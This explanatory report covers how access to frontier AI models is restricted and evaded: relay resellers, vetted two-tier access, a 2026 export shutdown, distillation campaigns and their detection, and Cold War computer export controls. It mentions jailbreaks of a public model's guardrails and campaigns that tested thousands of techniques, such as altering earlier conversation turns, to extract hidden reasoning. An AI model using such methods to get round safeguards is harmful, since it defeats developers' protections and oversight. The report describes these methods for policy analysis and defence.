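*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers during eight days of scanning the internet in 2026, and that the count later grew to more than 80,000. Longer searches find more servers, so the increase doesn't mean that the market grew sevenfold. The larger total may also include relays that had already shut down or moved to a new address.

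Both figures count relays, not users. In one group of 304 relays hosted in the United States, the researchers saw connections from more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay. At that rate, 10,867 relays would serve about 140,000 addresses and 80,000 would serve about a million. Both estimates are very rough, because the group may not be typical, a customer can use several relays, and many people can share an address. The addresses in this group uploaded an average of about 3.5 gigabytes each in eight days, far more text than one person could write. Coding assistants, which automatically send large amounts of code to the model, would explain some of that, and so would offices or smaller resellers whose users share an address.

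The scan also shows why the relays are hard to shut down. The 10,867 servers were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them. Nearly all ran one of two free programs by the same developer. The newer program has 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen of them sell access to models, and most of the others sell internet connections or accounts. Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the AI companies, which can block them, but a relay can return under another address.

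### One model, two levels of safeguards

Country and ownership bans apply to everything a company sells. Since 2026, developers have also used narrower controls for capabilities they consider dangerous, especially in cybersecurity. A model that can find a flaw for a company that wants to repair it can also find one for a criminal who wants to exploit it. Developers often can't tell from the wording of a request which purpose it serves, so they look at who is asking.

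Anthropic sells one model under two names. Fable 5 is for the public and has extra guardrails that limit what it will do in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer guardrails and is for approved organisations. In September 2026 OpenAI split access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. It was OpenAI's first model to reach what the company calls the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full functions. OpenAI said it would widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

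Under vetted access, the developer usually establishes who the applicant is and why it needs the model, loosens the safeguards for that applicant's accounts, and keeps monitoring how they are used. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, lets individuals apply by proving their identity and companies apply for whole teams. Anthropic chose the early users of Mythos itself, mainly companies whose software many others depend on.

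A power company or a browser maker is easier to vet than an independent security researcher, who may have the same need but no public record. Approving an organisation also leaves most of the checking to that organisation. If a developer approves 50 companies and each gives access to 200 people, 10,000 people can use the model after the developer has examined only 50 applications.

Little is public about how often vetting fails. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group of unauthorised people had used an early version of Mythos through an Anthropic contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. They didn't get in with a false application, so a stricter application process would not have stopped them.

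A two-level system can also fail at the public level. Nvidia disabled most of the H20's processing power before selling it, but Fable has all of Mythos's abilities behind software guardrails. A user who finds a way around them, known as a jailbreak, gets something close to Mythos without applying for access.

### The shutdown of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, in response to a report of such a jailbreak, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Mythos 5 or Fable 5 available abroad or to any foreign citizen inside the United States. Amazon had reported the jailbreak, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models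 had similar weaknesses. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company considered it technically impossible to block only foreign citizens at short notice. Anthropic's checks were designed to detect where customers were and, in selected cases, whether they were real people. A German engineer in California would have passed both checks but would still have needed a licence. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

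On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but he didn't mention Fable 5. So for a few days, approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5, the public version. The Commerce Department lifted both controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

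The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown points out that the letter treated access through an API as an export, contrary to BIS's long-standing advice on remote access. The letter also used a provision about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, to restrict foreigners from every country. An American company that had been using Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because the government withdrew the order, the court may have nothing left to decide, and the next letter could then rely on the same reasoning.

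At the same time, OpenAI voluntarily agreed to a White House request to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. But it said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to officials picking customers. The companies could hardly ignore such requests after June 12, since they had seen the government use a letter to shut down a competitor's best products.

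Amazon's finding was enough to prompt this escalation, because it suggested that the separation between the two levels of access would fail. The escalation was not a response to a foreign buyer evading a control.

### The control on closed model weights

The United States had already written one export control for AI models, but it covered only their weights, the trained parameters that make up the model file. BIS created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* summarises its scope. A company needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model anywhere in the world if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. Officials would presume denial of licence applications for recipients based outside a short list of close allies. Recipients in the allied countries could avoid the licence if they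 kept the weights in a facility that met security standards. The control also covered some weights that foreign companies had produced with American chips.

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, and a cluster of 20,000 would need nearly five months. That total is about 25 times the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for the main training of V3, so only the largest projects would have qualified.

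BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Controlling a closed model is pointless if anyone can download a better one. But the exemption meant that more closed models would become exempt as the best open-weight model improved, so a Chinese laboratory could have narrowed an American export rule by publishing a good enough model.

The control would have restricted a developer copying its model to a data centre in India, but not a user in Beijing sending questions to a server in Virginia. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley traces this distinction to BIS's earlier advice on hosted software. The control therefore left checks on ordinary users to the companies.

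In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the control along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The law firm Pillsbury notes that until the formal repeal, companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office to determine whether the announcement legally counted as a rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS formally removed the control on weights on November 19, 2026.

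BIS thus never enforced the control it had spelled out in detail, while a letter with no published threshold took two models offline for more than two weeks. A letter is faster, and officials can aim it at a danger they have just learned about, but other developers can't tell which capabilities would prompt one. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria in a temporary category of the control list while it works out a permanent rule.

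### Privacy, excluded users and lost traceability

Checking identity documents creates a risk that they will be stolen from the company or from a contractor it hires to handle them. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. Such a theft is harder to remedy than a stolen password because users can't replace their faces. Anthropic limits this risk by asking only selected users for documents, but that leaves more accounts unchecked.

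Some people avoid the identity check by using a relay, which gives them less privacy. The relay's operator can read everything they send, including their employers' code, and they have no practical remedy if it sells the logs. This does little harm to Anthropic, because the people affected aren't supposed to be its customers.

The bans also exclude people who pose no particular danger. A hospital in Shenzhen is barred just as a weapons laboratory is, and so is a European company that a Chinese group bought years ago. Such organisations are probably the most affected, since a company with auditors and a reputation is less likely than a student to buy access from an anonymous relay. The ownership ban therefore seems to work better against large, visible businesses than the existence of a resale market suggests. Alibaba could hardly run a public product on accounts that might disappear overnight,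 while a laboratory that needs a model's answers for only a few weeks can tolerate more disruption.

Live identity checks have created demand for real people's identities. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete checks for accounts that others will use. On an earlier black market for Worldcoin, a project that issued digital identities based on iris scans, scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. People who complete identity checks for a small payment may later have to explain what strangers did with the accounts.

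Developers also lose information they need for safety. Anthropic can normally connect an account's requests over several weeks and notice, for example, that a user is working towards an attack on a hospital's network. If 20 customers share a relay's accounts, that user's requests are mixed with other people's and may be split among several accounts. Suspending one account interrupts the 19 customers who did nothing dangerous, and the attacker can switch to another. Investigators who try to find out who opened the account will get the wrong name if the reseller paid somebody else to complete the identity check.

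## Copying a model by training on its answers

Anthropic says that some requests reaching Claude through resellers come from Chinese laboratories, which save the answers and train their own models on them. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of distillation to build competing models. The restriction is hard to enforce because the training happens on the customer's computers, where the provider can't see it.

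### How a second model learns from the first

A laboratory sends the teacher a large set of prompts and keeps the best answers. It then adjusts the student's parameters to make those answers more likely, one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gives a 10 per cent chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gives 50 per cent adds 0.7.

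Such a project can be small. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had a cheaper OpenAI model translate the answers, then used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

The teacher can also write practice problems, or grade the student's attempts so that the laboratory can reward the good ones. The teacher's reasoning traces, the steps it writes out before a final answer, are especially valuable because they show the student how to reach an answer.

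AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. They can do this more efficiently than an outsider because they can see the probability the original model assigned to every possible next token. If it assigned 60 per cent to "large" and 30 per cent to "big", the company can train the smaller model on both figures. An outsider usually sees only the word the original model produced.

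Distillation can transfer a model's style more readily than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often liked their answers as much as ChatGPT's own, but the models had improved little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. The paper concluded that a better base model would help more than training on more copied answers.

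A student model trained on another model's answers often doesn't inherit its safeguards. Many safeguards are separate programs that monitor accounts and block requests, so training on the answers doesn't copy them, and a collection of answers to coding questions contains few refusals to learn from. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that copied reasoning ability can help a student model with dangerous biological or cyber tasks, even when the copied answers contain little about either subject. Anthropic bases this on its own research but gives no figures.

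### Finding a pattern across accounts

A single prompt sent to distill a model can look like any other. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for careful, fully explained data analysis, which honest customers might also send. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

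Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a suspicious template fits 1 per cent of requests from an ordinary account and 3 per cent from an account that mixes a copying campaign with other traffic. After 100 requests, the campaign account will have sent about three that fit. But about 8 per cent of innocent accounts will have sent at least three by chance, and a provider that banned accounts on this evidence would ban them too. If the provider can link 1,000 campaign accounts, it should find about 3,000 matches in their 100,000 requests, compared with about 1,000 in the same number of ordinary requests. That difference is far too large to be chance. Linking the accounts is the hard part, and Anthropic does it using shared payment methods, synchronised timing and technical details of the requests.

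Some copying leaves even less of a pattern. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. Those people were using Claude for their own purposes, so their requests would look normal. Banning the vendors' accounts would stop new transcripts but couldn't recover those already sold.

### The accusations

OpenAI mainly suspected DeepSeek, which released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and had disguised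 their access by going through third parties. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI described the evidence as "indicative of ongoing attempts" to distil its models and those of other American laboratories.

DeepSeek had denied part of this when it published its R1 research in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. It told reviewers that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its web training data would have included AI-written text.

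In its first detailed accusations, on February 23, 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. It says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

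In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using fake accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts the alleged activity at 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, well within what a programmer might send.

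Anthropic's September report named seven laboratories and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
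| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company to collect customers' conversations. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. If that is true, Chinese companies that had chosen a domestic model were unknowingly sending internal documents to an American one.

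Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It says that it traced accounts through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of laboratory staff, and that other companies confirmed some of the findings. Outsiders can't check this without the logs. In the same week as the September report, three US agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. Five were also on Anthropic's list, and the sixth was StepFun. The advisory gives the accusations official support, but the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American companies.

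The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had commented when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. Alibaba hadn't responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June, and it didn't immediately respond in September either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits them to a new architecture.

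Others have defended the practice. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Critics of the accusations also point out that artists, authors and publishers are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission.

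### More copying or better detection?

The September count for Alibaba alone was more than nine times the February total for all three laboratories. Part of the increase could come from a change in detection. By September Anthropic was trying to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one, which would raise the count for each laboratory even if the amount of copying stayed the same.

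The two counts for Alibaba overlap, so they can't be added. If Anthropic had found all of the traffic up to June 5 when it wrote the June letter, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must have come in the following eight weeks. That would be 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 in the period the letter covered. This is possible, since Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day, but it would mean that Alibaba more than tripled its traffic around the time of a public accusation. Alternatively, Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter. Applying one detection method to stored records from the whole year would show how much of the growth was real.

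The totals may also include exchanges that never became training examples. Alibaba allegedly used Claude for AI research and building internal software as well as for distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it forwarded, so it may not have saved them all. Coding agents also inflate the figures, because one task can take dozens of exchanges.

### Hiding the reasoning and sharing warnings

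Anthropic has built classifiers to detect attempts to extract Claude's abilities. It also gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace, which makes the answers less useful for training. Some laboratories then found ways to make Claude reveal what the summary left out. One allegedly tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. With Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common step in such attempts. Withholding the full trace also makes it harder for honest customers to find out why a model made a mistake.

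Safeguards on one model can lead copiers to target another. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model, which Zhipu's staff considered less protected. A company that strengthens its own defences may therefore expose its competitors to more copying unless it also warns them.

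American developers exchange some warnings through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that they limit what they share because they aren't sure what competition law allows. It recommends that US competition authorities issue guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which said that properly designed information sharing was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Such guidance could cover lists of fraudulent accounts and descriptions of new techniques, since they reveal nothing about prices or product plans.

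### The White House memo and the threat of sanctions

On April 23, 2026, the White House science office issued a memo on what it called "adversarial distillation". It said foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, but didn't name any companies. The administration promised to share information with AI companies, develop best practices with them and "explore" ways to hold the copiers accountable. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the memo came shortly before President Trump's planned trip to Beijing.

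The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Under the bill, the government would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that had copied American models and the networks that supplied their accounts. It would publish a list of the copiers and decide whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their assets, but wouldn't have to. Just Security sees this discretion as an advantage because the government could offer to hold off on penalties if a laboratory stopped copying.

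In July, Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for covert campaigns that amounted to such theft. The government had listed no company over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

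Putting a company on the Entity List restricts what it can buy from American exporters, but doesn't stop it from copying a model through accounts opened under other names. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic says Zhipu was copying Claude in the summer of 2026. Sanctions would do more harm to a company like Alibaba, which has investors and customers around the world, but they could also lead China to restrict rare-earth exports again. IAPS, the think tank behind the location-verification paper, wants the government to address the link between distillation and access to chips (*AI Distillation Attacks*).

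American companies have mostly lobbied the government instead of suing, because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines illegal distillation, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Opening accounts with stolen payment cards is a crime whatever the purpose. Training a competing model on answers from a properly paid account may be only a breach of contract, and a court may not treat the answers as trade secrets, because the provider sells them to the public.

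### How much does copying contribute to Chinese models?

The US agencies wrote in their September advisory that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI development, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

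Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry. The review is independent evidence that distillation is common, but it doesn't measure how much distillation improved the models.

The best kind of evidence comes from training the same model with and without a teacher. DeepSeek published such a comparison in January 2025, using a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters as the student and its own R1 as the teacher. After reinforcement learning alone, the Qwen model solved 47 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, it solved 73 per cent. R1 itself solved 80 per cent. So a good teacher can make a large difference to a smaller model. But DeepSeek had full access to R1's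 reasoning, and the result doesn't show how much a laboratory gains when its own model is already close to the teacher's level.

Copied text makes up little of a large model's training data. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion, or 2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. But 151 million exchanges would be nearly 190 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Distillation can therefore contribute a lot to the later stages of training without replacing the first stage, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that he expects measures against distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and limits on rented computing to have more effect on the large training runs behind new ones.

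Zhipu planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. That suggests copying mattered, although it is one anonymous account of one model. The same week, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company claims, performs as well as models three or four times its size. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that Zhipu no longer needs to copy other models, because it could still be using answers it had saved earlier.

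The evidence about Moonshot is contradictory. The agencies say Moonshot used Fable 5, among other American models, to train Kimi K2 and K3. Anthropic's report, published the same week, describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed mainly at the Opus models and mentions an attempt to copy Fable only in connection with Zhipu. The agencies may have had other evidence, but the public record isn't enough to tell whether Moonshot's denial about K3 is true.

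The dispute also affects how to judge the chip controls. Anthropic argues that people wrongly treat good Chinese models as proof that the controls have failed, when the models depend partly on copied American abilities. It adds that large-scale copying takes advanced chips, so restricting chips also restricts copying. Anthropic supports chip controls and benefits from weaker competitors, but its first point is sound even if distillation explains only some of the progress, because a Chinese model's test scores don't measure how much computing power its developer had.

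### When the copy is published

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have released open-weight models. If a laboratory publishes a model trained on Claude's answers, Anthropic can ban the laboratory's accounts, but the ban doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Those people can run the model without an account, retrain it to remove any remaining safeguards, or use its answers to train another model. A developer who trains a model this way may never have contacted Anthropic and may not know where the abilities came from. Just Security cites research suggesting that techniques and abilities already spread among Chinese laboratories in this way, beyond the reach of controls on named companies.

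Sanctions couldn't recall the files either. But Just Security points out that they would create legal uncertainty for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

A published model doesn't change, so its developer needs new answers to keep up as the teacher improves. Better safeguards can slow the developer's next version, though they can't affect the one already published. Users also need hardware to run the model. At 8 bits per parameter, a model the size of GLM-5.4 takes up 750 gigabytes and needs at least six H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. The planned GLM-5.5, at about 3 trillion parameters, would need at least 22. Chip controls can therefore limit how many people in China use such a model at once, but a company in a country with unrestricted access to chips can run as many copies as it can afford.

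## Older export controls: Cold War computers and Russia since 2022

The controls on AI chips are only four years old, and much of the evidence about them comes from people with a stake in the conclusions. Two other cases are better documented. From 1949 to 1994, Western governments used a committee known as CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and the United States continued to limit sales of powerful computers to Russia and China after the committee disbanded. Since 2022, many of the same governments have tried to stop Russia from buying chips and other parts for its weapons. Buyers found ways around the controls in both cases, but buyers who evade a control may still get fewer goods, pay more or wait longer. A control can have some of these effects without the others.

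### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris, had 16 members by 1987: the United States, 14 other NATO countries and Japan. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) describes a shared list of restricted goods, frequent consultations and a power to prevent exports from member countries. A French company that wanted to sell a listed machine to Poland applied to the French government. If France wanted to allow the sale, it generally had to ask the other members for an exception, and any one of them could veto it. The veto kept members from making sales that others had refused. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, has no veto, so its members may sell what another member has refused to sell.

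CoCom was weak on enforcement. It was an agreement without the force of a treaty, and each country carried out its policies in its own way, as The Christian Science Monitor explained. A company that wanted to break the rules had to deceive only its own government's officials, whose job often included promoting exports.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach began in 1980, when Soviet buyers sought machines that could cut submarine propellers quiet enough to avoid detection. No CoCom member could legally sell them. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, wanted the $17 million contract and colluded with the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, according to The Christian Science Monitor. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* describes a second sale, in April 1983, of four more milling machines for $10.7 million.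 Toshiba Machine disguised these as drilling machines. Kongsberg supplied the computerised controls and told Norway's trade ministry that they were for simpler equipment at a civilian plant. All the machines were working in Leningrad by late 1984.

A former employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials asked Toshiba Machine, which denied everything, and they did not investigate properly until American pressure and press coverage forced them to in 1987. Lawyers hired by Toshiba then concluded that people "at the highest level" of Toshiba Machine had authorised the sales. Before 1987, Japan's control system had gone more than three decades without a major controversy, according to the National Academies. That clean record was therefore poor evidence that companies were complying. Norwegian investigators also found that several other Western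 companies had made illegal sales, which the US State Department called a "durable and well-established pattern" (Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*).

A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine only 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two executives suspended sentences. The fine was less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the value of the two contracts, which was nearly $28 million. Some members of Congress wanted a far costlier penalty, a ban on all imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg, but the Reagan administration opposed it, the Pentagon official Stephen Bryen told Multinational Monitor (1987). A 1988 law shut Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company out of the American market for three years, but barred the parent companies only from US government contracts.

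Both countries also changed their laws. In a September 1987 statement, published by the Reagan Library (1987), the White House welcomed Japan's heavier criminal penalties, stricter licensing and longer statute of limitations. The longer limit mattered because prosecutors had run out of time to charge anyone over the first sale. In January 1988 CoCom agreed to enforce its rules more strictly and to shorten its list of restricted goods, according to Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. In Becker's terms, the members were concentrating limited policing on fewer goods, which raises the chance of catching each offender.

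The control delayed the Soviet navy by about four years between looking for the machines and using them. It seems to have done little to limit how many the navy got, because a propeller factory needs only a few and the buyers got at least eight. How much the sale harmed the West is less certain. The Pentagon said the machines had made Soviet submarines much quieter, but the submarines had begun to improve before the machines arrived.

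### Computers during the Cold War

Large computers were harder to obtain secretly. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US Commerce and Defense departments, found few examples of a hostile country covertly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. Such machines cost tens of millions of dollars, and a handful of mostly American companies made them in small numbers. The Soviet bloc built copies instead, but its imitations of IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, began to appear only in the early 1970s.

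Part of the Soviet bloc's technological lag would have existed without CoCom's export controls, because Soviet factories were also bad at making ordinary consumer goods that nobody had embargoed. McLoughlin and Fergusson therefore give the controls too much credit when they write that the bloc's collapse revealed CoCom's impact because the bloc's technology turned out to be so poor. The controls also changed between American administrations. Under President Ford, the American company Control Data could sell computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, while the Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled several large sales in response to the invasion of Afghanistan and Soviet human-rights policy.

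### A limit that rose a thousandfold

Until the mid-1980s, exporters needed permission to send almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this unworkable, because factories all over the world were making them by the million. In 1985 the US government began lifting controls on the simplest ones and concentrated on supercomputers. It had made an agreement on supercomputers in 1984 with Japan, the only serious competitor. The two governments first used a list of about ten named machines, then replaced it in 1991 with a performance limit measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), a distant forerunner of TPP.

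| Announced or introduced | Limit (Mtops) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in "tier 3", about 50 countries including Russia, China, India and Israel; 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3; 6,500 for military buyers |
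| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The limit doubled about every 13 months on average. Some of the early increases came too late for manufacturers, whose products already counted as "supercomputers". When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it.

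Goodman and colleagues tried to make the choice of limit more objective. They argued that a computer control makes sense only if some important military problems require powerful computers, hostile countries are able to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make them controllable. From these conditions they derived two bounds, and a useful limit has to fall between them. Below the lower bound, sellers make so many machines and sell them through so many dealers that officials can't keep track of them. The upper bound is the computing power needed for the least demanding military uses that lie above the lower bound.

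In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. They found one group of military research uses starting at about 7,000 Mtops and a group of operational uses, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. A limit could be set between the lower bound and these uses, but they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They judged controls by price and delay as well as quantity. Below the lower bound, they wrote, the extra time, money and effort a country must spend to get around the control "diminishes rapidly".

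Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), were unconvinced. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) found that the study offered no empirical evidence that machines in this range were uncontrollable. The study had suggested that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units, but did not estimate the cost of tracking. GAO also found that countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from non-American suppliers without restrictions. The disagreement was partly about what "available" means. GAO looked at what foreign manufacturers would sell, while Goodman and colleagues were more worried about American machines that escaped the controls through dealers or changed hands when their first owners replaced them.

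### The sales to Sarov and Changsha

The 1996 rules let an exporter sell a computer of up to 7,000 Mtops to a civilian in Russia or China without a licence, and left the exporter to decide who was a civilian. The government issued 395 computer licences in fiscal 1995 and 42 in 1997. Within two years, powerful American computers had turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov and a Chinese military research institute in Changsha.

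An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations over the Russian sales and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Russia at first refused to return the machines, but after two years of talks it agreed to move them to a new civilian computing centre, also in Sarov. The Chinese institute's computer, a Sun Microsystems machine that a Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold without a licence, went back to the United States.

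Congress responded in late 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the US government before selling any computer above 2,000 Mtops to a tier 3 country. Officials had ten days to object, and inspectors had to visit the machines after delivery. The visits worked badly in China, where the Chinese government decided when they could take place. By January 2002 inspectors still had more than 700 checks to do. Even a completed visit confirmed only where a computer was, not how it was being used.

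The new law slowed the loosening but didn't reverse it. The president could still raise the limit by reporting to Congress and waiting. Clinton and George W. Bush raised it five times between 1999 and 2002.

### Clusters

By then buyers could also get a powerful computer by connecting many ordinary ones, which no rule about individual machines could prevent. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters that performed at about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the limit at the time. An Indian computing centre on the Entity List was advertising its own cluster design.

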